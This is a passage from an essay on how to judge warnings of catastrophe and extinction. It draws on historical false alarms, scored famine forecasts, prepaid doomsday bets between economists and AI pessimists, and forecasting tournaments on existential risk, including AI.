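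Researchers would copy each warning in its original words and record who made it, what was supposed to happen and by when. They would count repeated versions of the same warning once, and separate out warnings that are still pending or that people had acted on. One group of readers would judge whether each warning had come true as written. A second group would rate the argument for it without knowing the outcome. The researchers would have to disguise the technology for this second group, because anyone who read that train passengers would suffocate would know the warning was wrong.

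This sample would also include warnings of mass death that came true. It could not include a correct forecast of extinction, but we can calculate a false-alarm rate without one.

The results would still be uncertain. If researchers found a certain kind of warning in 5 of 100 independent quiet cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate would run from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. The largest possible likelihood ratio would then lie between about 9 and 61.

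The uncertainty is much greater for rare kinds of warning. Only eight full decades have passed since the end of 1945, and a warning that appears in 31 percent of quiet decades would be absent from eight in a row about 5 percent of the time. A kind of warning that appeared for the first time now could therefore still have a false-alarm rate of 31 percent. Estimating the rate at zero would remove the limit on the likelihood ratio, but at 31 percent the warning could do little more than triple the odds.

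The record already includes false alarms about extinction from scientists, who warned of cobalt bombs in the 1950s and nuclear winter in the 1980s. Both warnings depended on a war that never happened, just as the AI warnings depend on a machine that nobody has built, so anyone who counts the AI warnings should count these too. False alarms in two decades out of eight would be a rate of 25 percent, and the next such warning could then multiply the estimated odds of extinction by at most four.

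## Warnings of catastrophes short of extinction as a reference set

Observer selection hardly affects records of famines, wars and epidemics, because these leave plenty of survivors. People can therefore count the warnings that came true as well as the false alarms, and also the disasters that nobody predicted.

### The four outcomes

Warnings and disasters can combine in four ways. A warning may be followed by the disaster or not, a disaster may happen without a warning, and in most places and years there is neither. The table gives invented numbers for an office that decided each year, for 200 years, whether to warn a valley about floods.

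| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12 | 18 |
| No warning | 8 | 162 |

Of the office's 30 warnings, 12 came true, a precision of 40 percent. The office forecast 12 of the 20 floods, a hit rate of 60 percent. People who have just heard a warning will want to know the precision, while people who have heard nothing and wonder whether the office would have told them will care more about the hit rate. The office also gave warnings in 18 of the 180 dry years, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. A warning is therefore six times as likely in a flood year as in a dry year (a likelihood ratio of 6), and it raises the chance of a flood from 10 percent to 40 percent.

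Precision depends partly on how common the disaster is. Suppose the office moves to a drier valley, which floods only 20 times in 2,000 years, and forecasts just as well there. It forecasts 12 of the floods and raises 198 false alarms, so its precision falls below 6 percent. Each warning still multiplies the odds of a flood by 6. People who warn about very rare disasters will usually be wrong, even if they are good forecasters.

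### Cases for each cell

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that some prophecies of mass death have come true, and gave the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. But he didn't cite the warnings, and a disaster counts as a successful prediction only if somebody warned of it beforehand. AIDS probably doesn't count, because doctors first described the disease in 1981, when it had already been spreading for years.

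The Second World War belongs in the reference set. In his 1933 novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, H. G. Wells had a European war break out in January 1940, after a clash between Germans and Poles in Danzig. The real war began four months earlier, when Germany attacked Poland and shelled a Polish garrison at Danzig. Wells got much of the rest wrong, and he later announced that the end of all life was close.

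Another successful warning came before Covid-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. The new virus appeared within months. By most estimates it killed fewer people than that, but the board was right about the kind of disaster.

The best-known failed warning is probably that of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million.

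Global cooling is a less clear case. *Newsweek* ran a much-quoted article in 1975 about a cooling climate that might ruin harvests. But when Thomas Peterson and two colleagues later surveyed scientific papers from 1965 to 1979, they found seven that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming. Someone who counts warnings in magazines will therefore record a false alarm, while someone who counts papers will record a few false alarms and many more early warnings that turned out to be right.

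The swine flu scare of 1976 came from official experts. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the Spanish flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and one theory held that the deadliest strains came back after sixty or seventy years. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million to do it. The epidemic never came, and vaccination probably wasn't the reason, since only about 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine. The campaign also caused some deaths.

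Harms that few people foresaw are harder to find. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996), Mazur recalls that doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays in 1944, when he was a child. Doctors considered the treatment progressive, and thousands of children received it. Decades later, researchers found that it caused thyroid cancer.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | Second World War, Covid-19 | Mass starvation in the 1970s, global cooling, swine flu in 1976 |
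| Few or none warned | AIDS, thyroid cancer from X-ray treatment | Nearly everything else |

These examples show that each of the four cells contains at least one case. They can't be used to estimate precision or a hit rate, because they were chosen only to fill the cells.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, accepted only four of 88 candidates as false alarms, including swine flu. They were testing a common complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a suspected danger before the proof is complete. Critics say that following it will waste effort on dangers that don't exist.

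The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks. Most of their cases came from a handful of books and articles by people who thought society worried too much. They then checked each case against a definition, which required that regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and that later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They borrowed the phrase from climate scientists, who use it for confidence of 67 percent or more.

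Besides swine flu, three cases met the definition. American regulators put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because they believed it caused cancer in humans. They were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs. And in 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight to return and destroy much of the harvest.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, in the researchers' judgment, and for another third the evidence was still too uncertain to say. The rest were ruled out for other reasons. In some, critics had looked at only one of several possible harms. In others, the danger was real but removing it would have created a new one, as with the nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism. In still others, the alarm may have been false, but no regulator had acted on it.

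That last reason makes sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out false alarms that anyone scoring warnings would need to count. Hansen and colleagues excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. Large studies have found no such link, so the warning was false. Hansen and colleagues also excluded a claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

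Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that Hansen and colleagues had labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. In his view, they treated a risk as real when nobody knew of a safe dose, when regulators had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or when a study had found an association that might not be causal. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

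Critics had said acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk. The government research program they cite found harm to certain sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, but most forests were not known to have suffered. The warning that acid rain would damage some forests was therefore right, though it would have been wrong, at least by 1996, if it had said most forests.

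If every undecided case turned out to be a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33 out of 88, or from 5 percent to nearly 40 percent. Reopening the cases that Cox disputes could raise the number further.

But neither figure would be the share of all warnings that are false, because the sample includes only warnings that somebody had already accused of being false. It leaves out those that everyone accepts, such as the warnings about smoking. The study measures how often the accusers were right, which gives a reason to check the next published list of foolish scares before believing it. Because of this selection, the study also can't support Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers. They and their colleagues had collected the neglected dangers separately, as case studies of warnings that governments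 had ignored.

### Thirty-one health warnings

Mazur's sample comes closer to giving a precision. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. The cases came from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had chosen them because they were controversial. Decades of further research had since changed the verdict on many of them. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

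That is a precision of 58 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 74 percent, and another judge might have decided some cases differently. The sample also leaves out warnings that never became controversial because everyone accepted them or everyone ignored them. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the belief that warnings about technology are nearly always wrong.

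Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT, was among the exceptions. Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen, when the public still remembered a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

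All 31 cases in Mazur's sample began with a warning, so it excludes harms that nobody warned about and cannot show what share of harms were preceded by a warning. The X-rays he had as a child would have entered the sample only after somebody warned about them.

### Forecasts of hunger

Famine forecasters have a much larger record, and they began keeping it before they knew the outcomes. The US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Several times a year, its analysts place each district they cover in one of five phases, from minimal hunger to famine, and forecast its phase for the coming months. They publish forecasts for quiet districts as well as troubled ones, so the record includes all four combinations of warning and outcome without anyone choosing the cases.

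Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, scored these forecasts for both false alarms and missed outbreaks. They counted an outbreak when a district rose to phase 3 ("crisis") or worse and stayed there for at least two periods. The experts' forecasts of outbreaks had a precision of 71 percent and a hit rate of 51 percent. At those rates, the experts foresaw about 945 of the 1,852 outbreaks in the periods tested, missed about 907 and raised about 386 false alarms.

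The false-alarm rate would be the 386 false alarms divided by the number of quiet cases. If there were 20,000 quiet cases, the rate would be about 2 percent, and a forecast of an outbreak would have a likelihood ratio of about 26. With 10,000, the ratio would be about 13. In either case, an aid agency should take a forecast seriously, but it can't rule out an outbreak when there is no forecast, because half of all outbreaks came without one.

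The hit rate depends on how the researchers do the count. An earlier version of the study, *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021), gave almost the same precision, 70 percent, but a hit rate of 66 percent.

Many of the missed outbreaks could have been foreseen. Balashankar and colleagues built a model that combined the usual indicators, such as rainfall and food prices, with mentions of trouble in 11.2 million news articles. With its precision set at 80 percent, it predicted 1,677 of the 1,852 outbreaks. In Jamaame, a district of Somalia, news reports of violence began to rise five months before hunger jumped from phase 2 to phase 4 in July 2011. The researchers built the model years after these events, although they tested it on periods they had not used to train it.

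Other evaluations report accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, which can be misleading. The invented flood office was right in 174 years out of 200, or 87 percent, but an office that never warned anyone would have been right in 180. In *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024), Bertetti and colleagues found that FEWS NET's forecasts for 24 African countries and Yemen were 78 percent accurate. Repeating each district's last phase would have been about 76 percent accurate. Forecasts were around 92 percent accurate in Uganda, largely because Uganda has enough food most of the time, compared with 57 percent in Somalia and 60 percent in South Sudan.

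Most of the accuracy of food security forecasts comes from places where nothing changes, so forecasters' skill has to be judged by how well they predict changes. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found high accuracy overall in Ethiopia but mixed results when districts were moving into crisis. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the study to the Greater Horn of Africa and attributed the errors mainly to uncertainty about weather and war, with weather mattering twice as much.

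The forecasts also become less accurate as hunger becomes more severe. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, found 84 percent accuracy across 25 countries from 2009 to 2020, but accuracy fell sharply at the more severe phases, where forecasters tended to predict more hunger than occurred. Forecasts of famine itself were only 29 percent accurate, according to Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell (2024) in *Five levels of famine prevention*.

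This tendency to overpredict seems to be common. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared FEWS NET's forecasts for Somalia with those of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and governments that uses the same five phases. When either system's forecasts were wrong between 2017 and 2025, they mostly predicted too much hunger. *New paper*, a summary from the researchers' institute, HeiGIT, puts agreement with later assessments at 61.8 percent for FEWS NET and 64.5 percent for the IPC.

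Seyffer and colleagues think such caution is appropriate in humanitarian work, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose sending aid costs 1 unit and would prevent a famine that does 10 units of harm. An agency should then send aid whenever the chance of famine is above 10 percent. If it also issues a warning each time, about nine in ten warnings near that threshold will be false alarms. Low precision may therefore reflect a sensible choice about when to warn rather than poor judgment about the danger.

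The later assessments also need to be checked. Evaluators of FEWS NET usually compare its forecasts with its own assessments a few months afterwards, so they will miss an error that affects both. *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* (Tasoff, 2025) describes a check on the IPC's assessments. An area enters phase 3 when at least 20 percent of its people are going hungry. Researchers examined nearly 10,000 assessments and found a suspicious number just below that threshold. Using the same data, they estimated that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's estimate of 226.9 million. The researchers suspect that the committees choose the lower number when in doubt because they fear being accused of exaggerating. If analysts at FEWS NET do the same, some of its apparent false alarms were correct.

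### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some false alarms in these records may be self-defeating warnings, which people acted on in time. Hope Michelson, who led the study of IPC assessments, told Tasoff that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". Howe and colleagues suggest that this may be why so few forecasts of famine come true. Backer and Billing found that differences in the humanitarian response seemed connected with the pattern of errors, which fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it.

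Correcting for famines that aid prevented could greatly raise the estimated precision of famine forecasts, meaning the share that come true. Suppose that 29 out of 100 forecasts come true, and that aid prevents half of the famines that would otherwise have followed. Without aid, 58 of the forecasts would have come true, so the corrected precision is 58 percent. If aid prevents none, the precision stays at 29 percent.

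One way to find out would be to compare the warnings that donors acted on with those they ignored. The warnings of the 2011 famine in Somalia belong to the second group. Seyffer and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation which found that FEWS NET's warnings were timely and accurate but that decision-makers did not act on them. Howe and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 258,000 deaths. But one famine is little evidence, and donors may be quicker to act on the warnings that look most convincing, which would make the ignored warnings worse than average.

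A more recent warning is hard to score as right or wrong. In June 2026, two UN agencies named several places at risk of famine before the end of November, including the Burhakaba district in Somalia (WSLS, *UN food agencies warn acute hunger will worsen in 13 hot spots*, 2026). The day before, the United States had pledged $800 million to one of the agencies, the World Food Program. By the agencies' next report, the risk of famine in Somalia had receded (allAfrica, *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots*). Aid may have averted a famine there, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked. The agencies had also warned only of a risk, which can be real even if no famine follows.

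For the ozone layer, the evidence that people prevented the harm is much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so part of the harm had already happened. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases and later phased them out. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere has fallen since around 2000. A simulation published in 2009 by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated that without these controls, two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The simulation could be wrong about the amount, but measurements support the chemistry behind it, so it would be wrong to count this warning as a false alarm.

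The evidence on the year-2000 computer bug is weaker because people dispute why countries that made few repairs also escaped trouble. The bug made an unrepaired computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and the laboratory sent more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. This shows that the bug could do harm, but not that it would have crashed planes or launched missiles. Probably only the milder warnings were right. To settle the question, someone would have to compare repaired and unrepaired computers of the same kind, for example in power stations or air traffic control.

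Forecasters can misuse this excuse, since almost anyone whose disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning worked, but sometimes their own words rule it out. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Better crops did much to feed people in the following decades, but he had said that no such effort could prevent the famines, so his forecast was wrong.

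### Forgotten warnings and convenient matches

People search for warnings much harder after a disaster than after a quiet year. When a pandemic arrives, journalists look for the scientists who predicted it, but few people look up predicted pandemics that never came. Suppose forecasters gave 50 warnings, 10 of which came true, and a researcher finds all 10 but only half of the 40 false alarms. She will calculate that 33 percent of the warnings came true, when the true figure is 20 percent. People who collect silly predictions cause the opposite error, because they look for failures. Nobody knows which error is larger in the usual lists.

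Warnings about real harms can disappear too, which makes the hit rate look too low. Mazur describes Harrison Martland's studies of young women in New Jersey who had painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes with their tongues. Eighteen of them had died by 1931. From 1925 onward, Martland published warnings that swallowing tiny amounts of radioactive material could kill people years later. Dial painters changed their methods, but doctors increasingly used X-rays, even for acne and infected tonsils.

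Whether anyone had warned of the thyroid cancers therefore depends on how broadly we read Martland. He had shown that small doses of radiation inside the body could be deadly, and doctors could have applied that finding to their own treatments. But he was writing about radium, and Mazur notes that he aimed his warning at quack remedies, not his colleagues' treatments. It seems fairer to leave the cancers among the harms that few foresaw. A researcher who counted Martland's work as a warning of them would have to read the false alarms just as broadly.

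Vague warnings cause the same problem, because a reader who knows what happened can find a match for almost anything. In 1919 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that if the victors of the First World War set out to impoverish Central Europe, vengeance would follow, and then a civil war between reaction and revolution that would be worse than the war just ended. He gave no date, and his warning does not describe the Second World War very well, but many readers have since taken it as a prediction of that war.

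Luck explains some matches better than others. Suppose a very large war or epidemic begins in 4 percent of years. A prediction of one with no date is almost certain to come true eventually. A prediction for a randomly chosen decade has about a 34 percent chance of coming true, and a prediction for a randomly chosen year has a 4 percent chance. Getting the year right is therefore much better evidence of skill, which is why Wells's novel is more impressive than Keynes's warning, even though Wells missed by a few months.

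Even for professional warnings, the failure rate can depend on how we count forecasts. In 2017, as Howe and colleagues recall, there was widespread concern that Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen would all have famines at once. Officials or later analysts declared famine in two of these crises. The concern was false if we count it as one forecast of four simultaneous famines, but half right if we count it as four separate forecasts.

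Gaza raises the same problem with timing. In March 2024 the IPC warned that famine there was "imminent". The Straits Times' *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says* reports that Gaza was one of two places with a declared famine in 2025, and the declaration came in August, 17 months after the warning. Somebody who allowed six months for "imminent" would record a false alarm in 2024 and have to look for a later warning of the 2025 famine, while somebody who allowed two years would record a hit. Either rule would be defensible if chosen before looking at the dates.

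## How to score people who forecast extinction today

Living forecasters can settle many of these disputes in advance by writing down a date, a definition and a probability. Forecasting contests usually grade forecasts by the *Brier rule*, which sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives rain a 70 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, but it stops working for extinction because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred.

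### Why survivors reward a forecast of zero

Suppose Maria believes there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will die before 2040. The table shows her expected penalty if someone could grade her whether or not humanity survived, and then her penalty if humanity survives.

| Her answer | Expected penalty if every outcome counts | Penalty if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.196 | 0.0001 |
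| 10% | 0.170 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.25 |

If forecasts are scored in every outcome, a forecaster who thinks the chance of extinction is 20 percent scores best by saying 20 percent. If they are scored only when people survive, she scores best by saying 0, even if she thinks extinction is nearly certain. King's coin game avoided this problem because the player's friend was in no danger and collected the cookies either way, but extinction would kill the friend too.

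A forecaster's record on extinction can never improve. If Maria gives extinction a 20 percent chance at each of ten deadlines and humanity survives them all, her squared-error penalties add up to 0.4. A colleague who always says 0 will have a perfect record, even if humanity survived only by luck.

The record is still evidence. If Thomas is right that people may count their own survival as evidence, then living past 2040 favors a colleague who said 1 percent over Maria by 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. But her penalty would be 400 times his, which makes her look much worse than the evidence justifies. The comparison also assumes that both of them said what they believed, but this scoring method gives them a reason not to.

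The problem shrinks for less deadly disasters. Suppose Maria believes a disaster has probability p, and that if it happened, someone would be left to keep score with probability q. She gets her best expected score by answering pq / (1 − p + pq), which is also the rate of disasters survivors should expect to find. With p at 20 percent, her best answer is 18.4 percent if q is 0.9, but only 2.4 percent if q is 0.1. Contests about famines and ordinary wars can use the Brier rule almost unchanged.

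Forecasters care about more than their scores. A frightening forecast can bring attention and money long before anyone scores it, so public estimates of extinction risk could be too high as well as too low.

### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if she wins, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays his opponents first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth on that date.

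Suppose both men can borrow or invest at 2 percent a year above inflation. In thirteen years $100 would grow to about $129. The bet is then good for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance that he will have to pay the $200 is less than 65 percent, that is, if he puts the chance of doom above 35 percent. It is good for Caplan if he puts the chance of doom below 35 percent. The bet can show at most which side of 35 percent each man's estimate is on.

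Even that depends on the interest rate. At 5.5 percent, $100 would double in thirteen years, so someone who had to pay that rate for a loan could take the bet without expecting doom at all. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity.

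Caplan (2026) announced a more revealing bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Doubling money in under four years requires a return of about 19 percent a year, so the bet is hard to confuse with a normal loan. With interest at 2 percent, Colbourn can expect to come out ahead only if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 46 percent.

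Colbourn had already made a bigger bet that ends sooner. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a writer who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation.

Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. But only extreme pessimists would have reason to borrow on his terms. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction within four years still sees an 80 percent chance of having to repay a loan. The chance of never repaying would justify about 5.7 percentage points a year in extra interest, far less than Colbourn is paying. At Hubinger's figure, slightly more than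 10 percent over ten years, the extra interest is about one point. People like him should turn down Caplan's terms, and doing so doesn't show that they are insincere.

Prepayment also leaves some problems unsolved. A pessimist who saves the money for repayment gets little benefit from being right, and one who spends it may default if she is wrong. Prepayment also can't settle the effect on reputations in advance. Caplan may add another win to his record in 2030, but if he loses, nobody will be left to see it.

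Prediction markets have the same problem. A list of questions on Manifold's page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed a 7 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A trader who bought "yes" could never collect a final payout, even in Manifold's play money. A second version of the question, set to be canceled in 2027, stood at 12 percent. Canceling the question removes both the penalty for saying "yes" and the reward for being right.

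A reader of Caplan's blog had made a cleverer bet in 2008. He paid Yudkowsky $10 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human goals and the world is not destroyed. Years without such an AI count for neither side, so the bet is about what would happen once one existed, which we can't learn from having survived so far. Its weakness is that the two men would have to agree that a given AI was superintelligent.

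### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Organizers can score forecasts about 2100 now by asking people to predict what other good forecasters think. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* that people with strong records be split into two separate teams, with each person graded on how well she predicts the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to do its best to find the truth, the surest way to predict its median is to try to find the truth too.

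Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can still lead them to work carefully. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could agree on 500 million after careful modeling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the careful work, they can win only by doing it too.

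Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first competed for prizes under the Brier rule. The second competed to match the answers of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The third entered a lottery for prizes. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups did equally well, at −0.53 and −0.52, and both beat the third, at −0.34. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people said they were, the Brier group did slightly better than the matching group.

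The participants had good reason to expect superforecasters to be accurate about the next few weeks. Nobody has shown similar skill at forecasting extinction, and a person trying to match a panel's forecasts will copy its mistakes.

The mathematical argument for the method is also weaker here. In the researchers' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a mixture of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. The two numbers are the same unless she has reason to think the others disagree with her. But Maria, who puts the risk at 20 percent, may know that most of the other team says about 1 percent. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will report 10.5 percent, and if she cares only about the prize, 1 percent.

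Karger and colleagues recognized a related problem with private information. A forecaster who found, say, an article in a language few people read would ignore it if she thought the other team had missed it. They recommend large teams, because if each of fifty people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. Large teams don't help, though, when the other team has read the same arguments about AI and rejected them.

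Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called such measures a silver standard and warned that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They hoped that forecasts made this way would lose accuracy more slowly over long periods than ordinary forecasts, but they had not yet tested this.

### Earlier questions with answers

The same paper suggested breaking a distant question into a *conditional tree* of nearer ones. A forecaster might first estimate how likely AI is to pass a hard software test by 2030, then how likely very fast economic growth is in each case, and then how likely a catastrophe is at the end of each branch. Survivors can grade the early answers. The hard part is choosing early questions that bear on the distant one. The paper's example of a useless tree begins by asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series.

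A good question has a possible answer that could change people's minds and has a fair chance of occurring. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that people will probably learn nothing from asking about it. Small naval clashes are much more likely but less alarming.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own view. Among questions due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.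 The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, but it scored only about 6 percent of the maximum possible.

The study defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so some people might survive to check the forecasts. The sample was small, at eight superforecasters, and they were predicting how their own views would change, which people may do badly. Researchers can start checking the predictions in 2030.

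Probability theory also limits how much a tree can raise a skeptic's estimate. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. A skeptic who thinks a certain warning sign is 10 percent likely can't consistently say that seeing it would raise her estimate above 1.2 percent, because the warning sign and the catastrophe together can't be more likely than the catastrophe alone. To reach 20 percent, she would have to see events that are about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

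Survivors also cannot grade the last step of any tree in the ordinary way. If a forecaster gives AI a 50 percent chance of passing a test, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it passes, survivors can grade only the 50 percent this way.

### Forecasts that survivors can refute

Early in the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: humanity would die out, it would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and control all the major weapons. Survivors could test this prediction because it implied that anyone alive in 2001 would be living either in barbarism or under a world government, and neither had come about.

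This refutation works even for someone who takes her own survival as given. Suppose a pessimist in 1950 gives extinction a 40 percent chance, and barbarism, world government and a continuing muddle 20 percent each. An optimist gives the muddle 90 percent, extinction 4 percent, and the other two 3 percent each. Among worlds with survivors, the pessimist expects a muddle in a third and the optimist in about 94 percent, so finding a muddle favors the optimist by 2.8 to 1. If survivors also count their survival as evidence, the ratio is 4.5 to 1. If the two had disagreed only about the chance of extinction, a believer in the anthropic shadow could not have learned from surviving which forecast was better.

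Russell was wrong about how many ways there were to survive, but someone who accepts that could still think the danger of extinction was great. His defenders could also point to the escape clause, or say that the United Nations and the end of the Cold War were steps toward his third outcome. But the clause weakens the forecast, because almost anything people failed to foresee might fit it.

Some of the forecasts about AI could be tested in a similar way. According to Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, Yudkowsky has said that without breakthroughs in safety, everyone will die soon after AI smarter than humans is created. Traders put a 46 percent chance on him admitting he was wrong if the share of the world's income paid to advanced AI systems exceeds the share paid for human labor and some people are still alive within two years of that. He could reasonably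 reply that such machines might run an economy without being the kind he feared, so a fair test would need him to approve the wording first.

Russell's forecast could be checked on a fixed date, whatever people did. A forecast about what happens after someone builds a dangerous machine can be tested only if someone builds it, and a forecaster who was right would advise against building it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

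The largest attempt to combine several of these methods ran from June to October 2022. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made short-term and long-term forecasts, explained them, and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' answers well. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

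Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, but they mostly didn't. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were hard to remember. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields, since 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

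Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction. Under reciprocal scoring, this counts in favor of the low estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do, and a participant with a common view who assumed this would have scored well without knowing more about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which fits this explanation.

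By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The largest errors about AI were in the same direction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
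| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
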